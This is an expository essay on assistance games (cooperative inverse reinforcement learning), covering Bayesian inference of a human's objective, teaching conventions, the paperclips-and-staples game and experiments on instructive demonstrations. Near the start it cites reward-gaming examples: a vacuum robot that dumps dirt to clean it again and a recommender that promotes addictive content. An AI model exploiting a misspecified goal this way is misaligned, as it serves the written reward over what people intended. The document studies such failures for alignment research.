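# Planning for an objective only the human knows: why value learning becomes a game, and when that game can be solved

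## Why an unseen objective turns planning into a game

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a human and a robot share one payoff, which depends on an objective that only the human knows. The robot has to help her while inferring the objective from what she does. "Robot" here means any machine player, including software that helps someone find a file. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under that name, or CIRL for short. Most later writers call it an "assistance game".

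Designers usually build a goal-directed machine by writing down a goal and letting an algorithm find the behaviour that best achieves it. The model responds to a practical difficulty with this approach, which is that people are bad at writing down goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, forever. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) adds a commercial example, a recommendation system that maximises engagement and ends up promoting polarising or addictive material. A better optimiser makes such failures worse because it finds more of the gaps between the written goal and the intended one.

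In an assistance game, the robot's job is to do well by the human's objective, but it isn't told that objective and starts out unsure of it. The robot does not adopt the human's wants as its own. If it watches people in the morning, it should learn that they want coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. Under some conditions, this is still an ordinary planning problem. It becomes a game only under a particular combination of ignorance, evidence and foresight.

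### When the robot knows the objective

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. To solve the MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, and the value of a state under that policy satisfies

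$$V(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, V(s') \,\big],$$

where s′ is the state that comes next.

A person now joins the robot in the kitchen, and the robot knows that she wants tea and how she tends to act. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) shows that the robot still has an ordinary planning problem. It can treat her actions as part of how the world changes, like the time a kettle takes to boil. It can then combine the change that follows its own action and the change that follows hers into a single step with known probabilities.

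*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gets to a one-agent problem by a different route. If both players know the objective, one imaginary planner, which the paper calls a "hive mind", can choose the human's and the robot's actions together, and each pair of actions becomes a single action in an ordinary MDP.

In that second picture, two joint plans may be equally good, and the players may each start on a different one, like two people who step to the same side in a corridor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this coordination problem but leave it for later work. The players can solve it by agreeing beforehand which plan to follow, and neither has to find out anything about what the other wants.

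### When the robot will learn nothing more

Suppose instead that the robot does not know the objective. A hidden parameter θ determines which outcomes are good for the human, and the robot's belief is the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of θ. Most of what follows uses a small example in which the robot assigns a 60% probability to the human wanting tea and 40% to her wanting coffee. The payoff is 1 if the robot makes the drink she wants and 0 if it makes the other.

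If the robot has to start brewing before it sees anything, tea is worth 0.6 to it and coffee 0.4, so it makes tea. A different robot, entirely certain of a peculiar objective on which a cup of tea is worth 0.6 and a cup of coffee 0.4, would do exactly the same. This holds for plans of any length. If b(θ) is the belief, then

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar R(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta).$$

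The left side is what the uncertain robot maximises. The right side is an ordinary MDP with one known reward function, the average one. The step from left to right is valid because the course of events does not depend on θ. Whichever drink she wants, the robot sees the same things and so acts the same way.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, treat this collapse to the average as well known. In the CIRL paper the same group proves a version of it for a robot that has finished watching a human and now works alone: the best it can do is plan for the mean θ. (The mean θ and the mean reward come to the same thing when reward is linear in θ, as it is in their examples.)

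Maximising the average objective need not mean making the drink she most likely wants. If the robot can also boil the kettle and set out both jars, and this is worth 0.7 to her either way, it will do that. It chooses this option only because it has the largest of the three averages, though the choice may look like caution. A robot with no doubts about her objective and the same averages would make the same choice.

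So uncertainty about the objective changes how a robot plans only when the robot can still learn about that objective, in particular when the human is about to make a decision that depends on what she wants. The robot can then gain by waiting for her decision, which is the idea behind the off-switch paper.

### When her behaviour is the evidence

She reaches for a mug. Suppose that on days when she wants coffee she reaches for a mug nine times in ten, and on days when she wants tea only half the time, because she often drinks tea from a glass. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

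$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a \mid s;\theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a \mid s;\theta')\, b(\theta')}.$$

Here $\pi^H(a \mid s;\theta)$ is the probability that she takes action a in state s if her objective is θ. For coffee the numerator is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and for tea it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The robot's belief in coffee rises from 0.40 to 0.36/0.66, or about 0.55, and it switches to coffee. If she had not reached, its belief in tea would have risen to 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88.

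A robot that makes coffee when she reaches and tea when she does not gets the drink right with probability 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66. A robot that makes tea without waiting gets it right with probability 0.60, so watching her raises the probability by 0.06. If waiting carries a penalty of 0.02 (because the water cools, say), the robot should wait. If the penalty is 0.10, it should make tea immediately. A planner that replaced the two objectives with their average at the outset would calculate no benefit from waiting.

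All of this depends on the 0.9 and the 0.5, which the robot has to get from somewhere. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the established technique for inferring an objective from behaviour, usually gets them by assuming that the person acts as if she were alone and does what is best for her objective, or nearly so. A common version assumes she is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. She takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is how good the action is for her and β sets how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. Other researchers model specific failings. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for instance, describes an assistant for a person with biased beliefs, which has to decide, among other things, which of her past experiences to remind her of.

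Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot cannot skip the assumption and learn how she chooses just by watching her for long enough. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her "planner", the function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all her rationality and all her biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R). They make the problem as easy as possible by assuming the observer knows this policy perfectly, for every state.

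Even then, every reward function fits. For any R one can posit a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed policy. The case that ought to worry a designer is less contrived. For any planner p, define its negative −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat the opposite one, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

A perfectly rational person who wants R and a perfectly anti-rational person who wants −R act alike in every state. Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Doubling all the rewards is harmless because it changes no decision. When two objectives are indistinguishable in one environment, the observer can often separate them by watching the person in others. But more observation does not separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), because they produce the same behavior in every environment.

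Occam's razor does not favor the rational reading. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Flipping both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so the two readings are about equally simple. Some absurd readings are simpler than either. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner just outputs what she does. In another, she receives a reward of 1 for whatever she happens to do and greedily collects it. Both can be computed from the policy in a line or two of code. An account that people would accept as true must also contain a great deal of detail about human error, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

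These results are not equally firm. The sign flip follows from a line of algebra, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe their claim that the true account of a person is far from the simplest one as an informal conjecture with qualitative support. Any claim about program length also depends on the programming language, which they have to restrict to "reasonable" ones. The sign flip alone, though, is enough to mislead an observer. In the mug example, an observer who thought she tends to reach when she wants the other drink would swap the two probabilities, and the same reach would then lower the belief in coffee from 0.40 to 0.20/0.74, about 0.27.

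Asking her does not obviously get around this, since her answer is one more action, and an anti-rational person would give the wrong one.

The designer has to add assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and no amount of observation can supply them. Like them, I don't think the result is a reason to give up.

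People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and largely agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. A robot has such assumptions only if someone builds them in, and its conclusions about θ will be no better than those assumptions.

Once the robot has a model of how the human acts, planning is again a single-agent problem, but a harder one called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden part of the state. It plans using its belief, a probability distribution over possible states, because the belief contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

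Fern and colleagues put assistance in this form. Their hidden-goal MDP is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩, made up of states, possible goals, the person's actions, the assistant's actions, transition probabilities, rewards, the person's policy π, and the distributions that supply the starting state and the goal. The policy π is part of the problem description, like the transition probabilities, so the assistant takes it as given. It need not be optimal. The model is equivalent to a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, from which one is drawn at random. The assistant cannot see which one was drawn, but the person's actions provide evidence about it.

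In practice the assistant seldom knows π at the start. Fern and colleagues give it a prior that favours close-to-optimal policies, which it revises as it watches the user. This prior is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a fairly mild one. In one of their test cases, a person clicks through a tree of folders while the assistant offers shortcuts to the folder it thinks she is after. It seems fair to treat such a user as part of the environment, because she clicks through the folders much as she would without help.

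### When she expects the robot to read her

If the person in the kitchen knows that the robot is watching and will act on what it sees, she has a reason to choose her action partly for what the robot will learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this their main departure from the hidden-goal MDP, which treats the person's policy as a given part of the environment and so gives her no incentive to teach.

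Suppose, then, that she reaches for a mug only when she wants tea, and that the robot knows this. The same reach that raised its belief in coffee to 0.55 now proves that she wants tea. The movement is the same, but what she would have done had she wanted coffee has changed, and the robot cannot see that. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say the distinctive feature of assistance games is that the change in the robot's belief depends on both the action it observed and, through Bayes' rule, her entire policy.

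The table shows the probability that she gets the right drink under several pairs of policies, assuming that reaching carries no penalty for her and only the drink matters.

| Her policy | Robot makes coffee if she reaches, tea if not | Robot makes tea if she reaches, coffee if not | Robot always makes tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Reaches only for tea | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
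| Reaches only for coffee | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Always reaches | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other player. If she acts as if alone, the robot's best response is to read a reach as coffee, which gives a payoff of 0.66. But her best response to that robot is to reach only for coffee, which raises the payoff to 1. The robot assumed she would act as if alone, and by acting on that assumption it gave her a reason to do otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this can happen in teaching by demonstration, where an expert who only does the task well is not giving the robot the most useful lesson.

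Once she reaches only for coffee, neither she nor the robot has a reason to change policy. A pair of policies is an equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, and the table has more than one. In another, she reaches only for tea and the robot takes a reach to mean tea. Both pairs have an expected payoff of 1 and are optimal, meaning that no pair has a higher expected payoff. The bottom right corner is a worse equilibrium, in which she always reaches and the robot always makes tea. Their expected payoff stays at 0.60 because the robot learns nothing from her reach and she can't affect what it makes.

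The two good equilibria are two conventions about what a reach means. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a blue and a red button. Pressing blue to ask for the blue object is the obvious convention, but pressing blue to ask for the red one works just as well if the robot interprets it that way. The paper adds that people tend to settle on whichever pairing stands out. In the kitchen that is probably "a reach means coffee", because the human already leans that way when nobody is watching. The zeros in the table are the payoffs when she uses one convention and the robot uses the other. She then gets the wrong drink every time, and would have been better off with a robot that ignored her.

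This mutual dependence makes the problem a game. In a POMDP, we can write down the observation probabilities before solving the problem. Here they depend on the human's policy, which depends on how she expects the robot to respond, and the robot's response depends on those probabilities. Following this dependence naively leads to an infinite regress. As Fisac and colleagues describe it, the robot needs a belief about her objective, she needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on.

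There are several ways to stop the regress. If the human and the robot can agree on both policies before the human learns what she wants, an outside planner can compute the best pair for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this approach, but they note that it is not the same as solving the game for a real person, whom nobody can program. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the human's way of acting and the robot's way of interpreting her fit each other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac cut the hierarchy off after a few rounds: a human who acts as if alone, a robot that assumes she does, a human who anticipates that robot, and a robot that anticipates that human.

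Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, avoid the game by fixing a model of the human in which her actions depend only on the state and her objective, and then looking for the robot's best response. This brings back the one-agent problem, which they call an assistance POMDP, crediting earlier work by Shah and colleagues. The approach is sensible if people change little in response to the robot. If they do change, a model of how they behaved before they met it will become inaccurate. The mathematics can't settle how much real users adapt. Fisac and colleagues rely on psychological studies of teaching, in which people choose their examples with the learner in mind.

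### The formal definition

In the notation of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, who follow the 2016 definition closely, an assistance game is a tuple

$$\mathcal{G} = \langle\, \mathcal{S},\ \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \,\rangle$$

with these parts:

- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states of the world, which both players see;
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
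- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, the probability of each next state given the present state and both actions;
- $\Theta$, the set of possible objectives, one of which is the true θ;
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which both players receive;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probability distribution from which chance draws the starting state and the objective;
- γ, the discount factor.

At the start chance draws the state and θ, and only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout. Then the players act, collect the reward, see what the other did, and move to the next state. Her policy $\pi^H$ may depend on θ. The robot's policy $\pi^R$ may depend only on what it has seen. A pair of policies has the joint value

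$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big],$$

and an optimal policy pair is one that makes J as large as possible. An optimal pair is always an equilibrium, because a player who could do better alone would raise J. The bad corner of the mug table shows that the converse fails.

Hidden-goal MDPs and assistance games have nearly the same ingredients, but only the hidden-goal MDP includes the human's policy π in its tuple. The solution to an assistance game is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant.

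The distribution P₀ is common knowledge, which is a stronger assumption than it may look. Both players know the prior and see the same states and actions, so if they also take the same policy for the human as given, she can work out the robot's belief at any moment. She can then take that belief into account when she acts, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac include it as the input b in her policy, $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)$. A real user has no such access to a machine's probabilities. Fisac and colleagues assume that she estimates them from the robot's actions, and they treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

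No term in R rewards teaching or learning. If the human goes out of her way to teach, or the robot to learn, they do so because the robot earns more of their shared reward when it knows θ.

Versions of the definition differ in the order of moves. In the 2016 paper, the two players act at the same time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the human act first and the robot respond, while Fisac and colleagues let the human see the robot's action before choosing her own. The order determines what each player can react to within a step, so it can change the solution.

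The smallest version has a single round. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's policy is a function from objectives to her actions, $\pi_H : \Theta \to \mathcal{A}_H$, and the assistant's is a function from her actions to its own, $\pi_A : \mathcal{A}_H \to \mathcal{A}_A$. The mug example has this form, with two objectives, two human actions and two drinks. If neither player randomises, each has four policies, so checking all sixteen combinations finds the best pair. With ten objectives and ten actions on each side, each player would have ten billion policies, and the table of combinations would be too large to write out.

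### Relatives in economics

Economists had developed most of the components of an assistance game long before. In papers from 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi analysed games in which the players do not know one another's payoffs. He added a first move in which chance assigns each player a "type", drawn from a prior that everyone knows. Uncertainty about what a player wants then becomes uncertainty about a past event, which ordinary probability can handle. In an assistance game, θ is the human's type, and the off-switch paper uses that term. The shared payoff comes from team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s onwards to study organisations whose members share a goal but have different information. An assistance game is a team of two in which only the human knows the shared objective.

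*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects assistance games to signalling games, in which a sender who knows her type makes a move and a receiver reacts to it. In most signalling games the receiver has his own interests, so he must consider whether the sender gains by misleading him. In an assistance game the receiver is a robot trying to maximise the sender's utility, so she has no motive to mislead it. She also has a good reason to play, because she expects the robot's help to leave her better off.

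The principal–agent problem seems to be the closest relative of an assistance game, but its agent has desires of his own. A principal, such as an employer, sets incentives for an agent, such as an employee. Even an employee who learns exactly what his employer wants may prefer to go home early, so the employer still has to design a contract. A robot in an assistance game that learns θ has no remaining conflict with the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute misalignment in AI entirely to the difference in information, since a designer who could state the right reward function could program it in.

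That is true of the robot in the model, whose payoff is the human's by definition. Solving the game does not establish whether a given training process produces a machine with that payoff. Hadfield-Menell keeps the economists' term in the title of his thesis for a related reason. A designer who gives a machine an incomplete reward function has given it an interest of its own, and is in the same position as the employer with a badly written contract.

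## The paperclips and staples game: a human who teaches and a robot that interprets

In the mug example, the human could use reaching as a signal without giving anything up. Most actions also get something done, and the action the robot learns the most from may not be the one that gets the most done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a two-move game, small enough to solve by hand, in which the human has to weigh informing the robot against getting more done herself.

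The human's objective is a number θ between 0 and 1. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only she knows θ, and the robot starts out treating every value as equally likely. She moves first and makes two items. Her options, written as (paperclips, staples), are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The robot sees what she made and then chooses among (0, 90), (50, 50) and (90, 0). The game then ends, and both players receive θp + (1 − θ)q, where p and q are the total numbers of paperclips and staples the two of them made.

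The robot makes 100 items if it splits its effort between paperclips and staples but only 90 if it specialises in one, so specialising is better only when the human has a strong preference.

This game is a small example of apprenticeship learning, in which a person demonstrates a task and a robot later does it alone. Her two items serve as the demonstration in this game.

### The robot's best response to a human who acts as if alone

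Suppose she ignores the robot and makes the most valuable pair of items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2θ. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three options tie, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each. They call this policy "demonstration by expert" and write it $\pi^E$.

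A robot that knows she follows $\pi^E$ and sees two staples can conclude that θ lies somewhere below 0.5, with every value there equally likely. The mean is 0.25. The robot will get no more evidence, so it should plan for that mean. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 22.5. It makes staples. By symmetry, it answers two paperclips with ninety paperclips. If it sees one of each, the only explanation is that θ = 0.5, and it makes fifty of each, which are worth 50 where ninety of either kind would be worth 45. (A robot that allowed for the occasional slip would do the same, because the evidence from one of each is symmetric around 0.5.)

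The robot has just used IRL to form a belief about θ and then acted on the mean of that belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that no robot policy does better when the human follows $\pi^E$, so IRL is a best response to that one fixed policy. Versions of IRL that assume a noisily rational person are best responses to a different fixed policy.

The human's policy affects what the robot concludes from her actions. Suppose she made one of each whenever θ lay between 1/3 and 2/3. Two staples would then mean that θ is below 1/3, and the robot's mean estimate of θ would be 1/6 instead of 1/4. The robot would make ninety staples either way, because it makes only staples whenever the mean is below 4/9. With other numbers, the two interpretations could lead it to make different products.

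### Her best response to that robot

Now suppose the human knows how the robot will respond. Her choice of two items determines which ninety or a hundred others the robot makes. Let θ = 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
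| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If she acts as if alone, she makes two staples. The robot takes her for someone with an average taste for staples and makes ninety of them. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 from the robot's move.

For a general θ, as Hadfield-Menell sets it out in his dissertation, she is really choosing among 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips. Her payoff is

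$$\max\{\,92(1-\theta),\ 51,\ 92\,\theta\,\}.$$

The middle option is at least as good as the staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which means θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as the paperclips when θ ≤ 51/92. So her best response is to make one of each whenever θ lies in [41/92, 51/92], roughly 0.446 to 0.554. Acting alone, she would do so only at θ = 0.5.

Her own output also has a small effect on her choice. If only the robot's output counted, she would switch from making two staples to making one of each at θ = 4/9, about 0.4444, where ninety staples are worth the same as fifty paperclips and fifty staples. She instead switches at about 0.4457, because near 4/9 the gain from the robot's output is too small to outweigh the loss of about 0.11 on her own two items.

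### Why expert demonstration is not an equilibrium

The IRL robot's policy is a best response to $\pi^E$, but $\pi^E$ is not a best response to the IRL robot, so the pair is not an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this as a theorem: there are apprenticeship games in which

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E,$$

where br(π) is the best response to π. The office-supplies game is their proof. It is an existence result, so it leaves room for games in which an expert demonstration is also the best lesson.

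The human has three actions available, but an expert uses only two of them, except at one value of θ that has probability zero. The robot therefore almost never gets to use its sensible response to the third action, making one of each. Once the human cares about the robot's move, she uses that action too.

The process stops at the next step. Under her new policy, two staples mean that θ is below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so the robot still makes ninety staples. One of each means that θ is near the middle, so the robot still makes fifty of each. Because the robot's best response hasn't changed, its policy and her new one form an equilibrium, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify as the optimal one.

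They therefore warn that designers of apprenticeship systems commonly assume users will give expert demonstrations, when experienced users have a reason to give something else. Wrong assumptions about what users will do are a notorious source of software bugs. As an example, they cite an investigation of the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine.

How much is teaching worth in this game? The averages over θ that follow are fresh arithmetic from the game's payoffs and do not come from the paper. If she acts as if alone and the robot runs IRL, the average payoff is

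$$2\int_0^{1/2} 92(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 69.00.$$

With her best response it is

$$2\int_0^{41/92} 92(1-\theta)\,d\theta \;+\; 51\cdot\tfrac{10}{92} \approx 69.27.$$

The gain is only 0.27, or 0.4%. It comes entirely from the 11% of cases in which θ is near the middle, where the gain averages 2.5 and reaches 5 at most. Little more could be gained, since even a robot that could see θ, working beside a human who simply made her favourite items, would average only 69.28. The human's three possible actions already carry nearly all the information that the robot can use. The example is complete as a proof, but its 0.4% is not a good estimate of what teaching is worth in general, because the numbers were chosen to make the game solvable by hand.

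### Two conventions, and what happens when they meet

The analysis so far assumes that the robot takes staples to mean "I want staples", which we can call the plain convention. Under a reversed convention, two staples mean "I want paperclips", two paperclips mean "I want staples", and one of each still means "about equal".

The reversed convention is odd, but it is an equilibrium, because each policy is a best response to the other. Take a woman who cares only for staples (θ = 0). If she makes two paperclips, the robot makes ninety staples and she gets 90. If she makes two staples, the robot makes ninety paperclips and she gets 2. In general, making two staples brings a person 2 + 88θ in total and making two paperclips brings 90 − 88θ, and the best response is to make one of each for θ between 39/88 and 49/88. The robot therefore sees two staples only from people with θ above 49/88, and for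 them ninety paperclips is the best choice.

Its average payoff is 68.28, about one unit below the plain convention's, because the two items she makes herself are ones she doesn't want. By the same arithmetic, each of the six one-to-one matchings of her three actions to the robot's three products gives an equilibrium, with average payoffs between 68.28 and 69.27.

The next table pairs the policies with one another. It includes a robot that ignores her and always makes fifty of each.

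| Her policy | Robot on the plain convention | Robot on the reversed convention | Robot that ignores her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if alone | 69.00 | 24.00 | 51.50 |
| Plain convention | 69.27 | 24.80 | 51.49 |
| Reversed convention | 23.87 | 68.28 | 50.51 |

If she follows the plain convention and the robot follows the reversed one, the average falls to 24.80, less than half of the 51.5 she would get by making her favourite items next to a robot that ignored her. Her action still separates the staple-lovers from the paperclip-lovers, and in that sense the robot has learned a great deal about θ, but it makes each group the items intended for the other. The more strongly she prefers one item, the worse this is for her.

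The human and robot lose one unit if they both choose the worse convention, but more than forty if they choose different ones. Optimal play therefore depends on the human and robot already sharing a convention. A single planner that chose both policies by solving a POMDP would pick the plain convention and score 69.27, but a robot built with its half of that pair gets this score only if its owner happens to follow the other half.

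How sure of the convention does the robot have to be? Suppose it believes with probability p that she is on the plain convention and otherwise on the reversed one, and suppose that she won't adapt. From the table, reading her plainly is better than ignoring her when

$$69.27\,p + 23.87\,(1-p) \;>\; 51.49\,p + 50.51\,(1-p),$$

which holds when p is above about 0.60. Below about 0.40 it should read her in reverse. In between, it should make fifty of each whatever she does.

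In practice, few people would arrive at the reversed convention, because the plain one, like "a reach means coffee", matches what the human would do alone. Reasoning upwards from that behaviour can single out one equilibrium, and the human and the robot can also converge through repeated play. The plain convention also has the higher payoff here, though only by one unit.

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives an example in which nothing favours either convention. A human demonstrates a route across a map of grass and dirt. Later the robot must choose between a world that contains lava and one that does not. She is equally likely to like lava or to hate it, and equally strongly, but the demonstration map has no lava, and several routes across it are equally good. If she picks among the best routes at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. This is an equilibrium, because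 if the robot infers nothing from her route, she has no reason to pick one of the best routes over another. They would do better with a code in which one route means "I like lava" and another means "I hate it". She loses nothing by using such a code, but the opposite code is just as good, and if the robot assumed that one instead, it would take her to the lava when she hates it.

Hadfield-Menell observes more generally that actions that are useful in themselves help to stabilize a convention. When the human's actions matter only as messages, a mismatch between her code and the robot's can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. The office-supplies game lies between these cases, but the human's action is mostly a message because her items are worth at most 2 and the robot's up to 90.

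### Demonstrations on a grid

An exhaustive search finds her best response in the toy game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed an approximation for anything larger and tested one in a navigation problem.

The human starts in the middle of a grid and steers the robot for the first half of the time, while the robot records the path. The robot then starts again from a random cell and steers itself. Each cell has a list of features, which measure how close it is to landmarks that both players know. The reward for being in a cell is a weighted sum of its features, and θ is the list of weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The robot estimates θ with Maximum-Entropy IRL, a standard method that assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational, and then maximises reward under its estimate.

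They compared two demonstrators. The expert collects as much reward as possible during her half. The instructive demonstrator chooses the path τ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta \;-\; \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2 .$$

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the term on the left is the reward she collects. The vector $\phi_\theta$ holds the average feature totals that the robot would expect from a person with objective θ. The penalty pulls her path towards those totals, and η sets how much reward she will give up for this. The formula makes sense because, when reward is linear in the features, an IRL robot in effect tries to reproduce the feature totals it has seen. A noisily rational person might take any of many paths, and the instructive demonstrator has to approximate their average feature totals with a single path.

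In one illustrated example, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the maximum is. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, so the robot's estimate of the whole map is much closer to the truth.

The main experiment tested both demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn objectives, in one version with 3 features and in another with 10. The primary measure was regret, the reward the robot would have collected if it had known θ minus the reward it did collect. The second was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of paths that the estimated and true objectives would produce. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The third was the distance between the estimated and true rewards. Lower is better for all three, and Hadfield-Menell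 gives the figures in his dissertation.

| Demonstrator | Features | Regret | KL divergence | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3 | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| Instructive | 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert | 10 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 10 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrator did better on every measure (p < 0.0001). With 3 features, she nearly eliminated regret. With 10, she removed about three quarters of it, although the robot's estimate of the rewards was only slightly closer to the truth (a distance of 13.3, down from 15.3). She seems to convey the parts of the objective that affect where the robot should go and leave much of the rest untaught. The paper interprets the smaller gap in the KL and distance measures at 10 features as a sign that three weights are easier to teach than ten.

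A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected its instructive teacher to be. Maximum-Entropy IRL sets this with a parameter λ, which plays the same role as β in the noisily rational model. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. At λ = 0, the robot expects her to move at random whatever her objective, so it can't learn anything from her path. At very large λ, it expects almost only the single best path for each objective. Many objectives share the same best path, so she can't show the robot which of them is hers. The expert in the office-supplies game has the same problem, because she makes two staples both at θ = 0.1 and at θ = 0.49. At intermediate λ, the robot expects somewhat different behaviour for each objective, and the teacher can use those differences to show which objective is hers.

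The human in this experiment was simulated by a program that had exact access to θ and a model of how the robot learns. The program computed both kinds of demonstration. The experiment shows that an IRL robot learns more from instructive paths than from expert ones, but it provides no evidence that people produce instructive paths.

### When the teachers are people

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), first presented in 2016, provides evidence on this. Sixty people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the right goal. The others had to show a partner which goal was right, and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did. Some routes made the goal clear early, while others could have been leading to a different goal for most of the way. On the trials where this mattered, people who were showing took the revealing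 route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task. Those who were showing did this even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

In another experiment, sixty more people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles on the way to a goal. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, which gives eight possible objectives. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it wandered through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped back and forth. They returned to already visited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. Both groups still won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues fed the paths to a standard IRL algorithm that assumes its demonstrator is only doing the task. Overall, it recovered the true objective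 better from the showing paths.

So people depart from expert demonstration in the direction the theorem predicts, and an ordinary IRL robot benefits when they do. But the participants believed they were teaching another person, and they may have a different idea of what a machine can learn.

A pragmatic robot expects the human to teach it, while a literal robot assumes she acts as if alone. A pedagogic human, unlike a literal one, chooses her actions partly to inform the robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two robots to find the safer choice when the designer can't tell which human the robot will meet. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the robot's best response to her. Let H₁ be a pedagogic human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the best response to H₁. Then in any game with a shared payoff, H₁ with R₁ does best, followed by H₁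 with R₀, H₀ with R₀ and H₀ with R₁, though neighbours in this order may tie. This follows because R₁ is the best response to H₁, H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀, and R₀ is the best response to H₀. A literal robot with a teaching human therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot with a human who isn't teaching, even if H₁ is not a perfect teacher.

In the office-supplies game, the four values are 69.27, 69.27, 69.00 and 69.00. The literal and pragmatic robots behave identically there, so it makes no difference to the robot whether the human is teaching. The ranking doesn't protect against a mismatched convention, because all four policies are derived from what the human would do alone, and none of them uses the reversed code.

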